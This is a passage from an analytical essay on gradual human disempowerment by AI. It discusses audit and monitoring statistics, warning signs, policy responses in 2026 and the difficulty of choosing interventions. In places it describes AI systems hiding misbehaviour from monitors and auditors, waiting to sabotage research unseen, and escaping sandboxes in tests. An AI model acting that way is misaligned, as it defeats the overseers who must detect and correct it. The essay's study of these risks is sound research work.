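| Same model, better audit | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |
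| Worse model that hides more | 8% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Much worse model, very poor audit | 40% | 7% | 2.8% |

The observed rate rises in the second row although nothing has got worse. Something similar already happens in Anthropic's system cards, which report models' scores from an auditing toolkit called Petri. EleutherAI followed individual models through successive cards and found that a model's score for misaligned behaviour tended to get worse even though the model itself had not changed. Newer audits probably find more misaligned behaviour, as EleutherAI's model predicts. But Anthropic also changed the AI that judges the results each time, so a stricter judge may explain part of the rise.

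In the third row, behaviour gets worse but the observed rate falls slightly. EleutherAI expects hiding to cause this less often than one might fear, because deliberate evasion takes time to develop and has little effect at first. In most of EleutherAI's simulations, the observed rate therefore rises with the true rate, but by less.

The last row is close to a scenario that EleutherAI uses as an illustration but considers implausible, because it expects monitors to catch at least 30% of misbehaviour. Its evidence for this is indirect. In experiments where AI agents hid side tasks, monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of them, depending on how much the monitors could see. In cybersecurity, the share of intrusions that organisations detected themselves has stayed at about 43% for the past decade, while the time to detection fell from about 205 days to 11, so faster detection need not mean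 more complete detection.

### Paths that look alike

EleutherAI tested how well observed misbehaviour predicts the outcome in its simulations. It checked whether observed misbehaviour was above today's level at a given point in a run. A run counts as safe if the uncooperative share of AI labour stays below 10%, and 35% of the runs are safe.

| When AI labour is | Safe runs, if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today | Safe runs, if it is higher |
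|---|---|---|
| Equal to human labour | 60% | 29% |
| Five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

The 35% average implies that only about a fifth of the runs give the reassuring result when AI and human labour are equal (0.19 × 60% + 0.81 × 29% ≈ 35%). An alarm that went off in all the other runs would catch about 88% of the unsafe runs, but it would also go off in two-thirds of the safe ones. When AI labour reaches five times human labour, the alarm would catch about 93% of the unsafe runs and go off in only half of the safe ones.

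That improvement takes about a year if AI labour doubles every five months, as EleutherAI assumes. Among the runs that end above 20%, the fastest quarter pass that level within five months of AI labour equalling human labour. In those fastest runs, anyone who waited for the better reading would miss the chance to act early.

A good record never proves that a run is safe. For every safe run in the sample, EleutherAI found an unsafe one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. Observed misbehaviour can still justify an alarm, because many unsafe runs look unlike any safe run. By the time AI labour equals human labour, the observed misbehaviour in about a third of all runs differs from that of every safe run by more than one percentage point.

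An audit of 10,000 tasks could easily distinguish the current rate of 2.5% from a rate of 4.5%. But this helps only if someone knows which of the two rates belongs to the safe run. Which one does depends on leakage and self-propagation, and nobody has measured either well.

Even the most reassuring result in the table leaves a 21% chance of an unsafe run. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a security priority. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an unsafe run, with an uncooperative share above 10%, is much milder than the worst case. Still, anyone with a threshold that low might take precautions whatever the audit found, in which case they would have no reason to wait for a warning.

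### Auditing old models again

EleutherAI proposes to separate better audits from worse behaviour by applying each new audit to old models as well as new ones. Suppose a developer did this for four years and got these observed rates (the figures are invented):

| Model | 2026 audit | 2027 audit | 2028 audit | 2029 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2026 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| From 2027 | | 2.4% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
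| From 2028 | | | 2.3% | 4.4% |

If the developer published only each model's first result, its models would seem to be improving, with misbehaviour falling from 2.5% to 2.4% to 2.3%. In the first row, better audits have almost stopped finding more misbehaviour, so the 2026 model's true rate is probably a little over 4%. Its original audit therefore caught about 60% of its misbehaviour (2.5 ÷ 4.2). The 2027 model's measured rate is already higher than that of the 2026 model and still rising, so it behaved worse, and its first audit caught at most half of its misbehaviour.

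The method works because no audit can catch more than all of a model's misbehaviour, so the figures for an old model must eventually level off. They could also level off because research on audits has stalled, or because a system controls which misbehaviour the auditors find. EleutherAI acknowledges both possibilities, though it thinks the second would be difficult for a system to do. A newer audit could also raise the figures misleadingly by flagging more harmless behaviour as misbehaviour.

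Developers would have to keep old models usable, along with the audits and a representative sample of each model's work. Some of that work involved web searches, which are hard to recreate years later. Looking back can still be worthwhile without all this. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic discovered an incident from January.

The answers also come late. Suppose the figures for a model take 15 months to level off. If AI labour doubles every five months, there will be eight times as much of it by the time the developer learns the true rate, and that rate may no longer apply. EleutherAI suggests using older, better-understood models to build new AI, which would shorten the gap but give up some of the newest models' ability.

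### Green, orange and red

EleutherAI's David Johnston imagines using such measurements to keep AI development within safe limits. In the green zone, the risk of a takeover is low, the measurements work and there is a margin for error. In the orange zone, the risk is still low and the measurements still work, but the margin is shrinking and governments or developers must act to restore it. In the red zone, the risk is too high or the measurements are failing.

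The orange zone has to be wide enough for people to notice and respond before the red zone begins. Suppose it covers uncooperative shares from 5% to 10%, and the share rises by one percentage point every three months. The share then takes 15 months to cross the zone. If audits take nine months to reveal that the share has passed 5%, and a government takes another twelve to act, the response comes six months after the share enters the red zone. Starting the orange zone at 3% would allow 21 months, which is just enough, but it would also cause more false alarms.

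The scheme assumes that people starting to use it have some other reason to believe that the vast majority of AI work is cooperative, because uncooperative AI can then do little to undermine the monitoring. Johnston doesn't promise that the system would show people that they were already in the red zone. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's scale has to be readable at Levels 4 and 5, when AI systems may be concealing what they do.

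Nobody has yet shown that the starting point is safe. Based on EleutherAI's inputs, the true uncooperative share today could be anywhere from 1% to 67%. The top of that range comes from audits that deliberately provoke misbehaviour, but even EleutherAI's estimate of 5% is based on a guess.

The most difficult case is an AI system that behaves well almost all the time while it waits for a rare chance to do damage unseen. Johnston argues that such systems would struggle to sabotage the research that could expose them. If they can spoil only one project in fifty, the other 49 still go ahead. He considers this argument plausible but not conclusive. It is more reassuring about slow sabotage than about a single well-chosen act, which needs only one chance.

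### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists have another warning sign, called critical slowing down, that doesn't require counting misbehaviour. As a system approaches a threshold, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. In the earlier equation for the tax office, a small disturbance near the stable state shrinks at the rate 3*x*² − 1, which falls to zero at the threshold.

| Pressure to delegate *a* | Recovery rate | Time to undo half of a small disturbance | Correlation between one reading and the next |
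|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 0.83 |

The last column assumes one reading per unit of time. When an office recovers slowly, this week's staffing problem still affects next week's figures, so successive readings become more alike. The readings also vary more, because new disturbances arrive before the office has dealt with earlier ones. An analyst can look for both changes without knowing where the threshold is.

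The method needs a lot of data. Suppose an analyst takes weekly readings to find out whether the pressure has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, which would raise the correlation from 0.27 to 0.43. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the analyst needs about 280 readings from before the change and as many from after it, or almost eleven years of data. Throughout that time, the office must measure the same thing in the same way, and the random disturbances must stay about the same size. The pressure must also stay constant within each period.

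Nothing like this exists for control over AI. EleutherAI used five system cards to estimate how fast developers fix known misbehaviour, but the audit changed from one card to the next. Even good data would give no warning of a shock large enough to push a healthy system past a tipping point.

A single organisation can measure recovery more directly. A tax office could switch off its AI system for one day each year and time how long it takes to clear the backlog. If that takes two days the first year and six the third, with a similar workload, the office can see that its recovery has slowed without needing eleven years of statistics.

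### Reasons to expect opposition

Recognising a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. In August 2026, Jedlička criticised both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that moves towards disaster without serious opposition. He finds that their accounts lack the balancing feedback that comes from people who reinterpret a technology, organise against it and fight over it.

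Reinterpretation matters because people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, Jedlička notes, whether AI causes layoffs matters less than whom the public blames for them. The evidence on young people's jobs could therefore produce a strong backlash even though it is uncertain. An accurate warning from an audit, on the other hand, may produce no reaction if nobody sees it as their problem.

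Jedlička also expects opponents to be better organised than the machine-breakers were, since many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals. But people who work for AI companies or depend on them could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with money and political influence, so mobilisation can speed up the loss of control as well as slow it down.

He calls the most extreme response a "social singularity", the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect how people develop or govern it, so that a forecast of disaster could prevent it. He doesn't say in the paper how likely this is. He concedes that a failed revolt may strengthen the people in power and delay change for decades, and that although societies have often escaped technological traps before, they may have been lucky. He can also imagine sudden unrest interrupting a long, gradual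 decline. That would also fit the pattern of "gradually, then suddenly", but the sudden change would be people trying to take back control.

### Reasons to expect it to fail

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and give several reasons for doubt besides corporate lobbying and competitive pressure. Protest and revolution have always been a last resort, but a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect, without needing soldiers who could disobey. AI could also give states more influence over citizens' beliefs, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

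Kulveit and colleagues describe how society slowly developed "cultural antibodies" to spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. AI could produce subtler versions of these problems faster than people learn to recognise them. If the economy is booming in the meantime, many people may see no reason to object.

Jedlička replies that the argument only touches on conflict and assumes AI policing would be enough to prevent a revolution. He has a point, since a government would have to want to use AI this way and be able to rely on it, and governments that can suppress protest don't always do so.

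The two sides partly describe different periods. Most of Kulveit and colleagues' reasons apply once AI has replaced many workers, officials and soldiers. Jedlička's examples mostly come from times when people could still stop production by going on strike. In the invented country, a month-long strike cost the treasury 5% of its revenue in year 0 and 1.25% in year 15. Opposition is therefore most powerful early on, when audits and other warnings are least conclusive. By the time everyone agrees on the danger, the people who want to act may have much less influence.

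### How people responded in 2026

The events of 2026 can test only the early period, when people still have most of their influence. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and describes their commitments as voluntary. The commitments cover internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making them legally binding.

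On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, though the deadlines do make the promises easier to check.

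Congress could make such duties binding, but it had not done so by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI labour doubled every five months, it would grow twelvefold in that time.

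A fourth proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September, and Reason covered it in November 2026. It has not become law. Outside Congress, the public campaign Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

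In September, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

| Response | Binding in early December 2026? | Set off by an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord and its deadlines | No | Unclear, though it followed the summer's test incidents |
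| Three regulatory proposals in Congress | No, none is law | Possibly in part |
| Proposed ban on superintelligence | No, not law | Mainly a response to expected future systems |
| School bans | Yes, for students in those districts | Apparently not, since they concern everyday classroom use |

It is unclear whether the summer's incidents led to the measures in the middle rows. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. That closely fits the incidents, but it doesn't prove that they led to the draft. The accord came a few weeks after the incidents, but at the signing Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke about the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, which companies would want in any year.

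Jedlička was right that people would not stay passive. Opposition appeared well before any collapse, and the proposed ban is an attempt to stop a technology because of what people expect from it, as he predicted with his idea of a social singularity. But the ban is still only a bill, and a social singularity requires a response strong enough to change what developers do.

Kulveit and colleagues' account better explains which responses became binding. A school district can ban AI by itself and lose little to its neighbours, at least for a few years. An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers within months, and a country may fear losing to a rival. The only binding response in the table came where competition was weakest, and it does nothing to control how companies build AI. The year's events provide little evidence about their darker predictions, because none of these responses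 depended on overcoming an AI-equipped police force.

The clearest response to an incident came from a company, Anthropic, which began checking its own past tests because OpenAI had disclosed a break-out. This took weeks, while the bills could take years, but it depended on OpenAI choosing to disclose and Anthropic choosing to look. The accord's outside auditors could make such checks less dependent on goodwill if they can see the companies' records and publish what they find. If a company misses a January deadline, the White House's reaction will show how firmly it holds companies to voluntary commitments.

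## Why the effective intervention is hard to identify

A government that wants people to stay in control of AI could limit what companies build, pay for better monitoring or keep more trained staff in public offices, but it will have money and political support for only some of these measures. The fifth premise is that at any given moment nobody can easily tell which would work. There are several reasons for this difficulty, and more research would remove only some of them.

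### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can still steer a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this knowledge comes late because an early technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people build it into products, use it widely and organise their lives around it.

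Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is especially awkward for reliance on AI, which gives few signs as it grows. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, describes overreliance as silent, self-reinforcing and extremely difficult to reverse once it is part of institutions.

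Forecasts can also help cause what they predict. Collingridge called one version of this the "hedging circle". Energy planners expected demand to grow and built power stations just in case, consumers adjusted to plentiful electricity, and demand grew. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar circle in job training. If people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them learn to do it, and employers then need the AI. People looking back will see that the forecast came true, but will learn little about whether a different choice would have worked.

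Research can provide some of the knowledge earlier. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests trying to predict as early as possible the futures a technology might lead to, including which rules people living in them would accept. But some effects don't exist until millions of people use the technology, so no study can observe them sooner.

Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) points out. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that he wanted mistakes to be cheap to correct. He preferred small units, low fixed costs and a choice of technologies to one large system. Suppose a tax office can build its own AI system for 60 million crowns plus 2 million a year, or rent one for 10 million a year. Over ten years, building costs 80 million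 and renting costs 100 million. But if the office finds after two years that the system was a mistake, it will have spent 64 million if it built and 20 million if it rented. Renting has the lower expected cost if the chance of such a mistake is above about 31%, and the office can work this out without knowing what the mistake would be.

Competition makes this remedy harder to apply. Collingridge recognised that competition can narrow the range of options. An AI company that keeps an alternative design in reserve bears a cost that its rivals avoid. Genus and Stirling also criticise him for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence decisions when others have more power.

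### Causes without fixed shares

Even people with perfect records could disagree about which cause matters most. Imagine a government agency whose control over its work depends on how much it delegates to AI (*A*), how hurried its reviewers are (*B*), and how little of the AI's reasoning they can see (*C*). Together these put a load on the agency, and control fails when the load exceeds 10. Delegation and hurry make each other worse, so

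load = *A* + *B* + *C* + 0.3*AB*

If *A* and *B* are 3 and *C* is 2, the load is 3 + 3 + 2 + 2.7 = 10.7, and control has failed. With no delegation the load would be 5, so one official blames delegation for 5.7. With no hurry it would also be 5, so another official blames hurry for 5.7. Hidden reasoning accounts for 2. These shares add up to 13.4, more than the whole load, because both officials counted the 2.7 that arises only when delegation and hurry occur together. They could agree to split the 2.7 equally as a way of sharing blame, but they would learn nothing new about the agency by doing so.

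Investigators of the 2003 blackout would have had the same trouble assigning percentages to its causes. Trimming the trees might have prevented it, and so might a working alarm.

More research cannot find the true shares, because there aren't any. The agency only needs to know how far the load would fall if it changed something, and that has a definite answer. Reducing hurry by 1 lowers the load by 1.9 when *A* is 3, but by only 1.3 when *A* is 1. A measure that had little effect in a trial five years ago could therefore have a much larger one now that the agency delegates more.

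### Pressure that returns elsewhere

A measure can succeed where it applies but still fail overall. Researchers call this "policy resistance" when the system's response to the measure defeats it. *Embracing uncertainty, managing complexity* applies the term to healthcare reform.

Suppose an agency's AI makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 2% of them, or 200, contain errors that nobody catches. A new rule requires the agency's staff to review every decision carefully. They have time to review only 6,000, and the rate of uncaught errors among those falls to 0.5%, or 30 errors. The agency passes the other 4,000 decisions to a contractor that the rule does not cover, where the rate is 4%, or 160 errors. The total has fallen from 200 to 190, or by 5%, but someone who evaluated only the agency would see a fall of 85%.

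Companies that buy AI can undo a developer's work in a similar way. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expects that they "can and will ignore even effective mitigations". Pressure can also move between institutions, for example if companies use their profits to weaken a law that protects workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers some proposals but emphasises that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process it describes.

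Evaluators can catch much of this by following the work wherever it goes, in this case to the contractor. *Embracing uncertainty, managing complexity* also repeats Karl Weick's advice to try measures on a small scale and expand the ones that merit it. However, a small trial is better at revealing work shifted to contractors than at revealing lobbying. An industry has little reason to fight a rule that covers three offices, so the strongest resistance may appear only after the trial, when the rule is about to become national.

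### Measures that can work backwards

Making an AI system safer can lead to more errors if people respond by delegating more to it. Suppose a hospital gives an AI system 1,000 tasks a month and it gets 20 of them, or 2%, seriously wrong. The developer halves the error rate, which reassures the hospital enough to give the system 3,000 tasks a month, and the system's serious errors rise to 30. Patients still gain if the nurses who used to do the extra 2,000 tasks got more than 0.5% of them seriously wrong, but the hospital now depends on the system for three times as many tasks.

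*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that if researchers found out how one person can safely delegate to one AI system, companies in a race might become more willing to deploy very powerful systems. A solution that worked only for weaker systems could also create a false sense of security about stronger ones.

Subsidies can also either improve or reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a formal model to study the effects of making computing power cheaper for developers. In the model, whether safety improves depends on whether safety or performance increases faster with computing power. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors often helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm, so a government could correctly identify the more careful company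 and still make things worse by funding it.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take the idea much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. Chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. Likewise, they argue, if AI is certain to fail at some point, a safety measure that postpones the first failure gives AI time to become more powerful, which is likely to make the failure worse. They don't object to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

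Cappelen and colleagues discuss three ways to resist the conclusion. Optimists deny that failure is certain. Mitigators accept that failure is certain but want to limit the damage, as a safety net would for a climber. Holists consider what follows the first failure, such as what people would learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues reply to the optimists that safety measures depend on fallible people and that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas doing damage takes no precision.

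This argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose a low fall does 2 units of harm and a high fall does 5. If the climber is certain to have a low fall without chalk, but with chalk only risks a high one, then chalk reduces the expected harm whenever it brings the chance of a fall below 40% (0.4 × 5 = 2). A measure that prevents most failures can therefore be worth having even if the remaining ones are worse. The argument applies more strongly to measures that only postpone failure, or that hide the small failures people would have learned from.

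Researchers could measure how much more work hospitals delegate to a system when it becomes safer, because there are many hospitals to compare. They could also measure how safety and performance grow with computing power. But nobody can measure in advance how bad the first failure of a much more powerful AI would be.

### Two worlds that look the same

Researchers cannot run a controlled trial of a measure on the whole world, but they can sometimes test one mechanism in a laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and varied the maximum risk they faced, to test whether people respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind led to unsafe choices. If companies behave the same way,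 warning them about risk may help less than keeping any of them from falling far behind. But the experiment cannot show how this mechanism would interact with lobbying, elections or a shortage of skilled reviewers.

The agency shows why the combination matters. In world 1, delegation and hurry make each other worse, as before. In world 2, the harmful combination is delegation and hidden reasoning:

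World 1: load = *A* + *B* + *C* + 0.3*AB*

World 2: load = *A* + *B* + *C* + 0.15*AC*

Today *A* and *B* are 1 and *C* is 2. The load is 4.3 in both worlds (4 + 0.3 × 1 × 1, or 4 + 0.15 × 1 × 2), so the agency can't tell from its data which world it is in. The formulas agree whenever *C* is twice *B*. If hurry and hidden reasoning had always grown together in that proportion, no number of past records would help the agency distinguish the two worlds.

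The agency expects *A* and *B* to rise to 3 while *C* stays at 2. The load would then be 10.7 in world 1, where control fails, and 8.9 in world 2, where it survives. At that point the agency could easily tell which world it was in, but in world 1 it would find out by losing control. So it has to plan now, and it can afford to reduce one factor by 1:

| Measure | Fall in load, world 1 | Fall in load, world 2 | Largest shortfall from the best measure |
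|---|---|---|---|
| Less delegation (*A*) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| Less hurry (*B*) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Less hidden reasoning (*C*) | 1.0 | 1.45 | 0.90 |

The better choice between *B* and *C* depends on a fact the agency doesn't know. In world 1, reducing hurry lowers the load by almost twice as much as reducing hidden reasoning, but in world 2, reducing hidden reasoning is better.

The agency could tell the two worlds apart with an experiment that removes all hurry from some of its offices while leaving *A* at 1 and *C* at 2. The load there would be 3.0 in world 1 and 3.3 in world 2. If each office's measurement is typically off by 0.5, the agency needs about eleven offices for the difference to be twice the standard error. Research can therefore resolve this uncertainty when there are many similar offices and someone can measure the load. Neither condition holds for a whole society, where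 even the limit of 10 would be unknown. Kasirzadeh suggests setting such limits by combining risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring.

### Useful without being best

The agency still has good options. Reducing delegation works as well as any other measure in world 1 and nearly as well as the best measure in world 2. It is the best choice on average unless the agency is more than about 86% sure it is in world 2. The other two measures also help. In world 1, any of the three would bring the load below 10, but reducing hidden reasoning would leave it at 9.7, so a further shock of 0.5 would cause a failure.

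The main reply to the fifth premise is that we can know of interventions that would help without knowing which is best. The case for the premise often rests only on evidence that we don't know which is best.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) develops a method for choices of this sort. It defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the main forces affect one another, how likely different values of the key parameters are, or how to judge the outcomes. Because a strategy optimised for a best guess may do badly when the guess is wrong, the book recommends looking for robust strategies, which do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures.

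A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining a guess about how the world works with a strategy. Analysts propose a strategy that seems to do well, and the computer searches for futures in which it fails. They then revise the strategy and repeat the search. When Lempert and colleagues tried this on sustainable development, no fixed strategy was robust. A strategy that people could adjust as they learned more did better, but it could not remove every risk.

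The result depends on which futures the analysts include. The agency might have overlooked a third world, in which the load is *A* + *B* + *C* + 0.15*BC*, which also equals 4.3 today. Once *A* and *B* have risen to 3 in this world, reducing delegation lowers the load by 1.0, compared with 1.3 for hurry and 1.45 for hidden reasoning. Reducing delegation is the weakest measure here, and including this world raises its largest shortfall from 0.15 to 0.45, the same as for hurry. Lempert and colleagues consider it worse to leave out a future that matters than to include an impossible one, because people can examine and discard impossible futures later.

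Cost can also change which intervention is best. Delegation saves money, so reducing it may be expensive. If the agency's budget buys a reduction of 1 in *B* or *C* but only half as much in *A*, reducing delegation becomes the worst choice in both of the original worlds. The agency can then limit its regret by dividing the money. Spending two-thirds of it on hurry and one-third on hidden reasoning lowers the load by 1.6 in world 1 and 1.15 in world 2. In each world, this is at most 0.3 less than the reduction from the best single measure it could afford.

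All three measures help in all three worlds because every term in the formulas adds to the load. The agency is unsure how much each measure would help, but it knows that none would do harm. The reply is much weaker for measures that can do harm, such as the subsidy for a slightly more careful developer. Even a measure that helps may not be enough. If *A* and *B* rose to 4 in world 1, the load would be 14.8, and the best single reduction would still leave it at 12.6.

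### Where a small push might do most

In her 1999 essay *Leverage Points*, the systems scientist Donella Meadows ranked places to intervene in a system by effectiveness. She put numbers such as taxes, subsidies and standards near the bottom, although they get most of the political attention. She ranked the strength of feedback loops, access to information, the rules, and the goals of the system higher. In her view, slowing a reinforcing loop usually achieves more than strengthening the balancing loops that oppose it.

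Similarly, in EleutherAI's model, lowering self-propagation by about 30% has roughly the same long-run effect as tripling monitoring. However, the smaller change isn't necessarily easier to make, and nobody knows how much money or effort it would take.

Reducing delegation is the agency's best option in the first two worlds because delegation is part of the harmful combination in both. It loses this advantage in the third world, where the harmful combination is hurry and hidden reasoning. Finding an effective intervention therefore requires knowing how the causes are connected, and experts often disagree about that.

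Meadows called her list tentative. She also repeated a warning from Jay Forrester, another systems scientist, that people often know where a leverage point is but push it in the wrong direction. Her ranking can help researchers decide where to look, but they cannot use it to predict what a particular measure would do.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting has value when better information might change the decision, but it has less value when an available measure already works well in either world. Suppose the agency thinks worlds 1 and 2 are equally likely and all three reductions cost the same. Reducing delegation now would lower the future load by an average of 1.6. If a one-year study could identify the true world with certainty, the agency could choose the best measure for that world and lower the load by an average of 1.675, so the study is worth 0.075. If reducing delegation were politically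 impossible, the best immediate choice would be to reduce hurry, which would lower the load by an average of 1.45. The study would then be worth 0.225, three times as much.

A possible point of no return limits how long the agency can wait. Suppose that during the year it might pass a point after which none of its measures works, and that acting now would prevent this. Counting only the benefit the agency would lose, waiting is the better choice if the chance of passing that point is below about 4.5% (1 − 1.6 ÷ 1.675). Without the option of reducing delegation, the threshold is about 13%. Both thresholds are lower if the study may give the wrong answer or if passing the point does further damage.

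Nobody can estimate such a chance for society as a whole, so nobody can calculate how long governments should wait. But the arithmetic shows that governments need a stronger reason to wait when they already have a measure that works fairly well under most theories.

Better evidence could also help public bodies decide where to spend their money. Uuk and colleagues point out that these bodies have to divide limited resources among many risks, and they already do so differently. South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Uuk and colleagues conclude that continued research on loss of control should be part of the foundations of AI governance.

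Governments can usually act and learn at the same time. The agency could delegate a little less everywhere while running its experiment on hurry in eleven offices. If the results pointed to world 2, it could move money to making the AI's reasoning easier to see. This works only if the agency can still change its mind, which is harder once a measure has its own budget, staff and supporters.

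## What the proposed interventions could change

Some proposals for keeping control of AI would help people see how much influence they are losing. Others would limit what AI systems can do, preserve what people can do without them, or slow the development of new ones. Organisations have tried a few of these measures on a small scale, but the most ambitious exist only as models or arguments.

### Measuring people's influence

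*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) begins with measurement, because people can hardly respond to a loss they haven't detected. It proposes tracking AI's share of the economy and what AI systems spend without supervision, and using the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. Statistics offices could start now, and if they start late, they can't go back and collect a baseline.

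The figures would have to separate AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. Kulveit and colleagues list how to do this as an open research question, and Chin and colleagues describe a study of management consultants that shows why it is hard. Consultants who worked with AI at every stage and questioned its output became more skilled at using it. Those who gave it selected subtasks and made the judgements themselves improved in their own field. Those who left both analysis and evaluation to the AI gained neither kind of skill. A survey of AI use would count all three groups the same way, so a government would learn more by testing what people can still do.

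The loss of control may also be too subtle to detect in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might cede authority before anyone notices the small decreases in control that led to it. It suggests methods similar to time-series forecasting or long-running studies, but adds that even for military AI, researchers first need a formal definition of disempowerment. Such methods also need years of consistent data. An occasional exercise without AI, like the tax office's day with its system switched off, would give an army a rougher measure sooner.

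### Limiting what AI can reach

Stix and colleagues propose limits that people can set without knowing which AI abilities are dangerous, since researchers still disagree about that. They start with the deployment context, which is the task and its setting. An AI system that transcribes an army's archives is much less dangerous than one that helps to choose its targets. They would then restrict a system's affordances, which are its means of affecting the world, such as internet access. They would also restrict its permissions, which are the actions people have authorised it to take with those means. For example, a system might be able to read a social media site but have no permission to post.

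Each AI system should get only the access its task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list this principle first among ten for managing AI agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

The invented ministry's AI system stopped payments to 300,000 households in one weekend. If its permissions had required an official's approval to stop more than 500 payments a day, it would have stopped 1,000 that weekend, and the 100 caseworkers could have dealt with them by Tuesday.

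Evidence from 2026 suggests that such limits help if they are strong and someone checks that they are in place. In AISI's sandbox tests, the monitor missed many escapes from the weakest sandbox but caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complicated actions. Anthropic's test incidents began with a configuration error.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to weaken the limits, because an AI system with less access is less useful. More capable systems might also persuade people to grant them access, or find ways around the limits. Society would then enter a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control, and either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger one. Nobody can rule out malfunctions for a system's whole working life, so Stix and colleagues think society is highly unlikely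 to stay in this state without ever losing control.

Their conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and it would approach certainty in the long run. But if better safeguards cut the yearly chance by a tenth every year, the chance of a disaster ever happening would stay below about 18%. Living with the vulnerability may therefore be less hopeless than they suggest, as long as safeguards keep improving faster than pressure undoes them. They recommend combining emergency plans, testing and close monitoring for this situation.

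Kulveit and colleagues would apply limits to society as a whole. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions and stop AI systems from owning assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue could fund human participation in important sectors. These measures would reduce delegation, so they would be most effective before institutions come to depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the measures would serve "mostly as stopgaps". Companies gain more from evading a limit when it sacrifices more value, and a country that forgoes the benefits may fall behind countries whose people have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a stopgap can still be an important step towards something more robust.

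Required oversight can also become a formality, because a law can require people to sign off much more easily than it can make them review carefully. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people thought mocked the country's pro-democracy movement. An AI tool had allegedly written the slogan. According to Chin and colleagues, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

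### Keeping people able to act

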